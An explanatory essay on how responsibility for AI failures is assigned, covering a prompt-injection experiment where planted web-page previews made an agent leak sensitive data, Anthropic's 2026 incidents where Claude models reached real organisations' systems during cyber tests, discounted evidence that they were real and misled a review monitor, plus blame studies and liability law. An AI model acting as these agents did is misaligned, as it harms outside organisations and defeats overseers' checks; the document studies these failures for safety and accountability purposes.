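Lan and colleagues' experiment supports this approach. They planted instructions in the web-page previews that an agent loads automatically. In 480 runs on a small model, the agent sent out sensitive information about 89% of the time. Checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Defences in the prompt gave limited protection, while system and network controls, such as a list of approved websites, worked much better. The attack rate may not apply to larger or better-defended models, but a list of approved sites doesn't depend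 on the model's judgement. The list can still fail if an attacker can collect data through an approved site.

Strict limits also prevent some legitimate work. An assistant that loses its privileges whenever it reads a client's email can't send the documents the client asked for, even if the user wants it to. David C accepts that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

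Limiting privileges helps less when the output itself is harmful. A chatbot needs no special access to write dangerous instructions, and a car's vision system has to interpret road signs to do its job. A safeguard has to evaluate the content, which may require another neural network with similar weaknesses. Detecting attacked images doesn't avoid the problem. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting them is equivalent to classifying them robustly.

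## How responsibility shifts with the level of description

If an assistant forwards private email to a stranger, one engineer may say that the model misjudged who had written the instruction. Another may say that the developer should never have let the model send email without the user's approval. Both can be right, because they describe the same failure at different levels. But the two descriptions call for different repairs, and may make different people liable for the damage.

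### Causes, blame and liability

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) separate four kinds of responsibility for accidents involving AI. Causal responsibility means being a cause of an outcome, or an important factor in it. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for it. Legal responsibility, or liability, can mean having to pay compensation, obey a court order or accept punishment. Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a job, such as testing a product before release.

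A person or a network component can have one kind of responsibility without another. An attention head can cause a failure, but nobody can sensibly blame or sue it. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake without having contributed to it.

Blame also depends on what someone should have known or done, as a formal model by Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, illustrates. In their main example, an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. They measure the blameworthiness of introducing this system by how much it raises the chance of an error:

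δ = max(0, P(error with the AI) − P(error with people alone))

If errors rise from 5% to 8% of decisions, δ is 0.03. Qi and colleagues reduce this figure if the AI makes decisions cheaper.

For a single mistake, they ask whether a person working alone would have avoided it. If so, they hold two parties responsible: the AI, and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on. They hold the same two responsible if the person would have made the same mistake but the AI never asked. Asking would have changed nothing in that case, so the failure to ask had no effect on the outcome. The blame comes from a standard that the AI should have met. (Whether an AI can deserve blame at all is a further question, which the model takes for granted.)

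### Two kinds of level

People use "level" in two ways. One refers to size, from a component to the whole network, the deployed system and the organisation that runs it. Training belongs on the same list because it produced the network.

The other comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed three questions about any system that processes information: what its goal is, what steps, or algorithm, it uses to reach that goal, and how its physical parts carry out those steps. For refusal in a language model, the goal is to withhold help with harmful requests. The algorithm is to recognise harm, let that signal trigger refusal, and begin the answer with a "no". The implementation is the set of heads and directions that carry out these steps.

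Marr's questions apply to systems of any size. An email product, like the model inside it, has a goal (sending only what the user wants sent), an algorithm (asking for approval before sending) and an implementation in software. Calling a failure "algorithmic" therefore doesn't specify whether the problem is in the model or in the product around it.

Explanations at different levels are often compatible. A classifier may fail under attack both because its training photographs contained a fragile pattern and because certain channels respond to that pattern. Retraining it on photographs without the pattern might stop the attack, and so might removing those channels.

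Two accounts compete when they predict different results from the same intervention. They also compete in practice when they lead to different repairs, because developers have limited time and may stop after the first repair. The conflict is sharpest when one account implies that the other's repair will fail.

### Bugs or features

The dispute over whether adversarial examples are "bugs" or "features" is partly about what the network is supposed to do. A network that uses a fragile but predictive pattern is working well if it is supposed to predict the labels of photographs like those it trained on, but is faulty if it is supposed to classify pictures as people do. No experiment can settle this part of the dispute, because both sides can agree on everything the network does and still disagree about what it should do.

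The rest is a real disagreement about causes, because the two accounts predict different results when someone tries an attack made for one network on another. The attacks made by Ilyas and colleagues and by Nakkiran showed that both causes exist, so each account is right about some attacks.

Crawford and colleagues found that the two causes also need different repairs. A developer therefore needs to ask which cause explains a particular attack, not which explains adversarial examples in general.

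### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In these tests, a model reads a fictional scenario and has to find a secret on another machine. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests.

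Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) initially called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around a model. On this account, the models attacked real systems mainly because they had good reason to think everything was simulated.

In September, Anthropic revised that view, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing) and recklessness (continuing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm). The table lists the main causes at each level, with an assessment of the evidence for them.

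| Level | Cause | Repair | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Internal signs of doubt that were missing from the written reasoning | None yet | Weak |
| Network | Discounting evidence that the systems were real | Change how the model weighs such evidence | Strong for Claude Mythos 5 |
| Training | Too few tasks that reward stopping | Add more of them | Moderate |
| Deployed system | Open internet access and no safeguards | Isolate the test and block dangerous actions | Strong |
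| Organisation | Poor checks on the test and gaps in testing before release | Inspect partners' systems and test for these behaviours | Strong |

The misconfiguration was a cause, since the models could not have reached outside systems without it. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain why the models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped only after it recognised a real company.

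Fixing the misconfiguration would also have left the models' behaviour unchanged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, which the British AI Security Institute reported in August. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions there too.

#### Testing what the model believed

If a mistaken belief fully explained the incidents, better evidence should have stopped the models. Anthropic tested this on Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour concerned it most. It showed fresh copies of the model each output from the incident separately, without the preceding history. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

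Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to a harmful plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It stopped taking the original route only when told explicitly that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

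This is good evidence of a cause inside the network, because Anthropic changed what the model had read and kept the model the same. It also counts against the July account. However, the explicit statement had an effect, so the model's belief mattered somewhat.

Belief seems to have mattered more for the internal research model. When Anthropic replayed the point where the model had stopped, it stopped again within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the situation was real into the model's reasoning, it stopped every time. The test's design also contributed, because the model's original target had shut down, leaving it with an impossible task and no way to give up. When Anthropic added a command for ending the task without penalty, the model used it in every replay, within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

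In July, Anthropic also suggested that a prompt listing the permitted systems would probably have prevented the incidents. The replays cast some doubt on this. A reminder of the task's limits made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. These runs lasted hundreds or thousands of turns. Still, a limit stated at the start might work better than one added after the model has chosen a plan.

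#### Training, monitoring and Anthropic's own decisions

Anthropic looked for a single cause in training and didn't find one. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 3% of recent models' training episodes, but they didn't become more common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have directly rewarded them.

A decision about training probably contributed. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only rewarded behaviour was accepting failure. The other was trained without those tasks and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between runs, so Anthropic released it, though it now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake.

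A later experiment by Anthropic partly supports this. Anthropic trained another copy from the same point midway through training, using a wider range of such tasks. It then scored biased reasoning in simulated tests from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the new copy. More of this training evidently helps, but the comparison doesn't show that the smaller set of tasks Anthropic left out would have prevented the incident.

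Anthropic used a tool that translates the network's activations into text. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained a sign that they were real. Such tools can produce false output, so Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive, and it didn't identify a component to remove or repair.

The model's reasoning can also mislead other parts of a system. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript past a monitor that reviews models' actions afterward. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, apparently because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The cyber safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three incidents the company studied closely, but it had switched them off for the tests, as is usual.

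Anthropic's pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution, but Anthropic has now added one. In 150 simulated runs of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do to real systems. Anthropic was also judging its own work, and it has signed an agreement with the evaluation organisation METR for an independent investigation.

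### Systems made of several models

Each run in the incidents involved a single model, but many products combine several. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses an image-captioning system that Nushi and colleagues studied in 2017. One model detects objects in a picture, another uses the list of objects to write 500 possible captions, and a ranking model chooses among them.

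For one picture, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported one with low confidence, the language model had written an odd sentence about it, and the ranking model had chosen that sentence anyway. Any of the three could have prevented the mistake. But it is hard to say which one worked incorrectly, because nobody had specified how the language model should treat objects detected with low confidence or what makes a caption correct.

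Kästner and colleagues compare this with software that calculates taxes. If the final figure is wrong, an engineer can check whether each part gave the right output for its input. A part that correctly processed a wrong number from an earlier part isn't at fault.

Repairing one component can make the whole system worse. An image-captioning system wrongly mentioned a computer in its caption for a picture of a teddy bear with glasses. When Nushi and colleagues corrected the object detector's list, the new caption included a person who wasn't there. The language model probably scored captions with glasses on a person higher than captions with glasses on a bear. Replacing a component with a perfect one is therefore an unreliable way to test whether it was responsible for a failure, because the other components may have adapted to its usual errors.

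#### Statistical fault attribution

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, avoid the need for a full specification by testing whether each model's output stays consistent. For example, adding fog to a picture may hide some objects, but it shouldn't make a detector report new ones. They run the system on the original and altered inputs, and count a failure whenever at least one component breaks its consistency rules. Each component's score is

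FCᵢ = (failures in which component i was inconsistent) / (all failures)

They then divide each score by the sum of all the scores to get a share. If a detector was inconsistent in 80 of 100 failures and a classifier in 40, their scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and their shares are two thirds and one third.

In a rail-inspection system with one detector and five classifiers, the detector scored highest under every kind of image damage listed. In fog it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. Chowdhury and D'Souza present these scores as shares, but the three scores for altered brightness add up to 1.05, so they can't all be shares.

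The method also treats a component as more suspect if it runs on only one of the two inputs. If the detector misses a speed sign in the fog, the speed-sign classifier never runs on the foggy picture, so the classifier's score rises because of the detector's mistake. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not causation. The scores can help engineers decide where to look first, but finding the cause still requires an intervention.

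#### Four diagnostic levels

In some failures, every component seems to work. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. To diagnose such cases, they propose four levels:

- Technical component: a model, data source or tool gives a wrong result.
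- Operational loop: an agent picks the wrong tool, skips a check or fails to stop.
- Agentic conduct: the agent's actions go beyond its authority or break rules on matters such as honesty and privacy.
- Network and governance: agents amplify one another's errors, or people fail to oversee them.

Pan and colleagues place recent cybersecurity tests, including Anthropic's, at all four levels. An agent found a way out, carried on past the intended boundary, affected real systems without permission and exposed weak oversight. The levels are useful for identifying separate controls, such as automatic stopping rules for the loop and limited permissions for conduct. But the four events are mostly stages of one sequence, and the levels don't show which intervention would have mattered most. Training also has no level of its own, although it may explain why one model carries on where another stops.

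### How people assign responsibility

People's judgements of cause and blame depend on who chose the harmful action and on how finely the system is described. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read short stories in which an AI hacked bank accounts, then rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings from an experiment in which about 50 people read each version.

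| Story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells the AI to make money by hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| A person tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Blame followed the same pattern, but with a larger gap between the person and the AI when the person had ordered the hacking (86.7 versus 47.4). When the AI was already choosing the means, letting it choose the goal too made no significant difference. Anthropic's tests are most like the middle version, since people set the goal and the models chose how to pursue it.

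Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money. When the person chose hacking, participants rated the person's causal role above 90 and the AI's below 30. In the original roles, a person who gave an AI the same instruction had received 50.9. Participants may have thought that a person is freer to ignore an AI than an AI is to ignore a person, but the experiments didn't test this explanation separately.

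Adding a developer who had failed to test the AI lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. Participants saw the developer as about as much a cause as the AI, although the AI had done the hacking.

The most relevant result for levels of description came from splitting the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the person had asked only for money, participants rated the model's responsibility at 68.7 and the tool's at 78.4. The person's rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0, even though the person had given the same instruction in both stories. The researchers recruited separate groups for the two experiments, so some of the difference could come from the participants. Participants seem to have divided responsibility among the parties, although they could have rated everyone highly.

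#### When the AI can't take a share

A court has to divide fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign blame they would otherwise give to an AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, such as a leaked manuscript or lost business data. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company deploying it. Then they learned that an AI isn't a legal person and divided the fault again without it.

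In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues measured where participants reassigned that fault, and one participant's figures illustrate the method.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
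| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

This participant shifted fault to the victim and the user by either standard. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73% gave the victim or user more fault than they would have received if the deployer had taken over the AI's share. By the proportional standard, 27% did.

The higher figure assumes that the deployer should absorb all of the AI's fault, which many people may not accept. The lower figure is a fairer description of what participants did. However, no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included, so part of the shift may only reflect participants reconsidering their first answers.

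### Who absorbs the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system they could barely control. The operator protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. Ryan and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an operator becomes a "liability sink" for outputs they didn't create and may not understand.

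Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that the roles have reversed and the model now gets the blame, "in explanation if not in law". According to Singhal, companies' safety frameworks and recent laws describe failures as models deceiving, escaping control or pursuing their own goals. California's law, for example, counts some deception of a developer by its model as a critical safety incident, but its definition leaves out whoever prompted or configured the model. Singhal traces a model's judgement to people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers, drafted its guiding principles and set its safety thresholds. On this view, saying that a model "went rogue" hides the fact that those people failed to foresee the situation.

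Anthropic's revised assessment partly fits this argument, because it moved attention from the test setup to the model. But the same investigation led Anthropic to examine its own training decisions and admit a mistake. Studying a model's faults can therefore reveal human responsibility as well as hide it. The replays also show that the model contributed to the failure. Singhal accepts that a model can be a cause, but denies that it is the sole author of what it does.

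The experiments suggest that both patterns could occur in the same case. People may blame the AI when they explain what happened, then shift some of that blame to its user when a court asks them to leave the AI out, which would make the user the crumple zone. Singhal proposes holding people and institutions accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. Responsibility would then often fall on the developer or deployer instead.

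### How the law places liability

In an American negligence case, a victim generally has to show that someone owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Part of proving causation is the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the breach. Several causes can pass it at once, so the law needs rules for dividing the cost. In Anthropic's case, the misconfiguration would probably pass, and so might the decision to run the tests without real-time monitoring.

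Nguyen and colleagues illustrate these rules with a victim who loses $100,000. The victim is 1% at fault, defendant A is 1% at fault, and defendant B is 98% at fault. Under contributory negligence, the victim's 1% bars any recovery. Under comparative negligence, the victim can recover $99,000. If the defendants are only severally liable, A owes $1,000 of that. If they are jointly and severally liable, the victim can collect the full $99,000 from A, which matters if B has no money.

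Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. If jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to a user who can't pay, the victim could still collect from a deployer who was also at fault. The rule wouldn't help when blame moved only to the victim, as it did in 24% of the answers that blamed the AI.

Jurors might invent fault in a wealthy company to make sure the victim gets paid. In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how their percentages would affect payments under different rules. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold that changed who had to pay, compared with 3 of 131 under rules without such thresholds. The effect seems small, but hypothetical victims may arouse less sympathy than real ones.

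Other rules assign liability whether or not a particular person was careless. An employer is liable for harm that employees cause in their work, and some legal scholars would apply a similar rule to AI. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. For products released from 9 December 2026, a victim doesn't have to prove negligence, and companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable. A 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions instead divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases, according to how much each contributed.

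According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American jurisdiction has adopted a rule like the European one for AI products. If one did, an organisation that one of Anthropic's models had broken into might be able to claim from Anthropic, depending on the rule's wording, without proving negligence in setting up the test or training the model. Anthropic and Irregular could still settle between themselves who should bear the cost.
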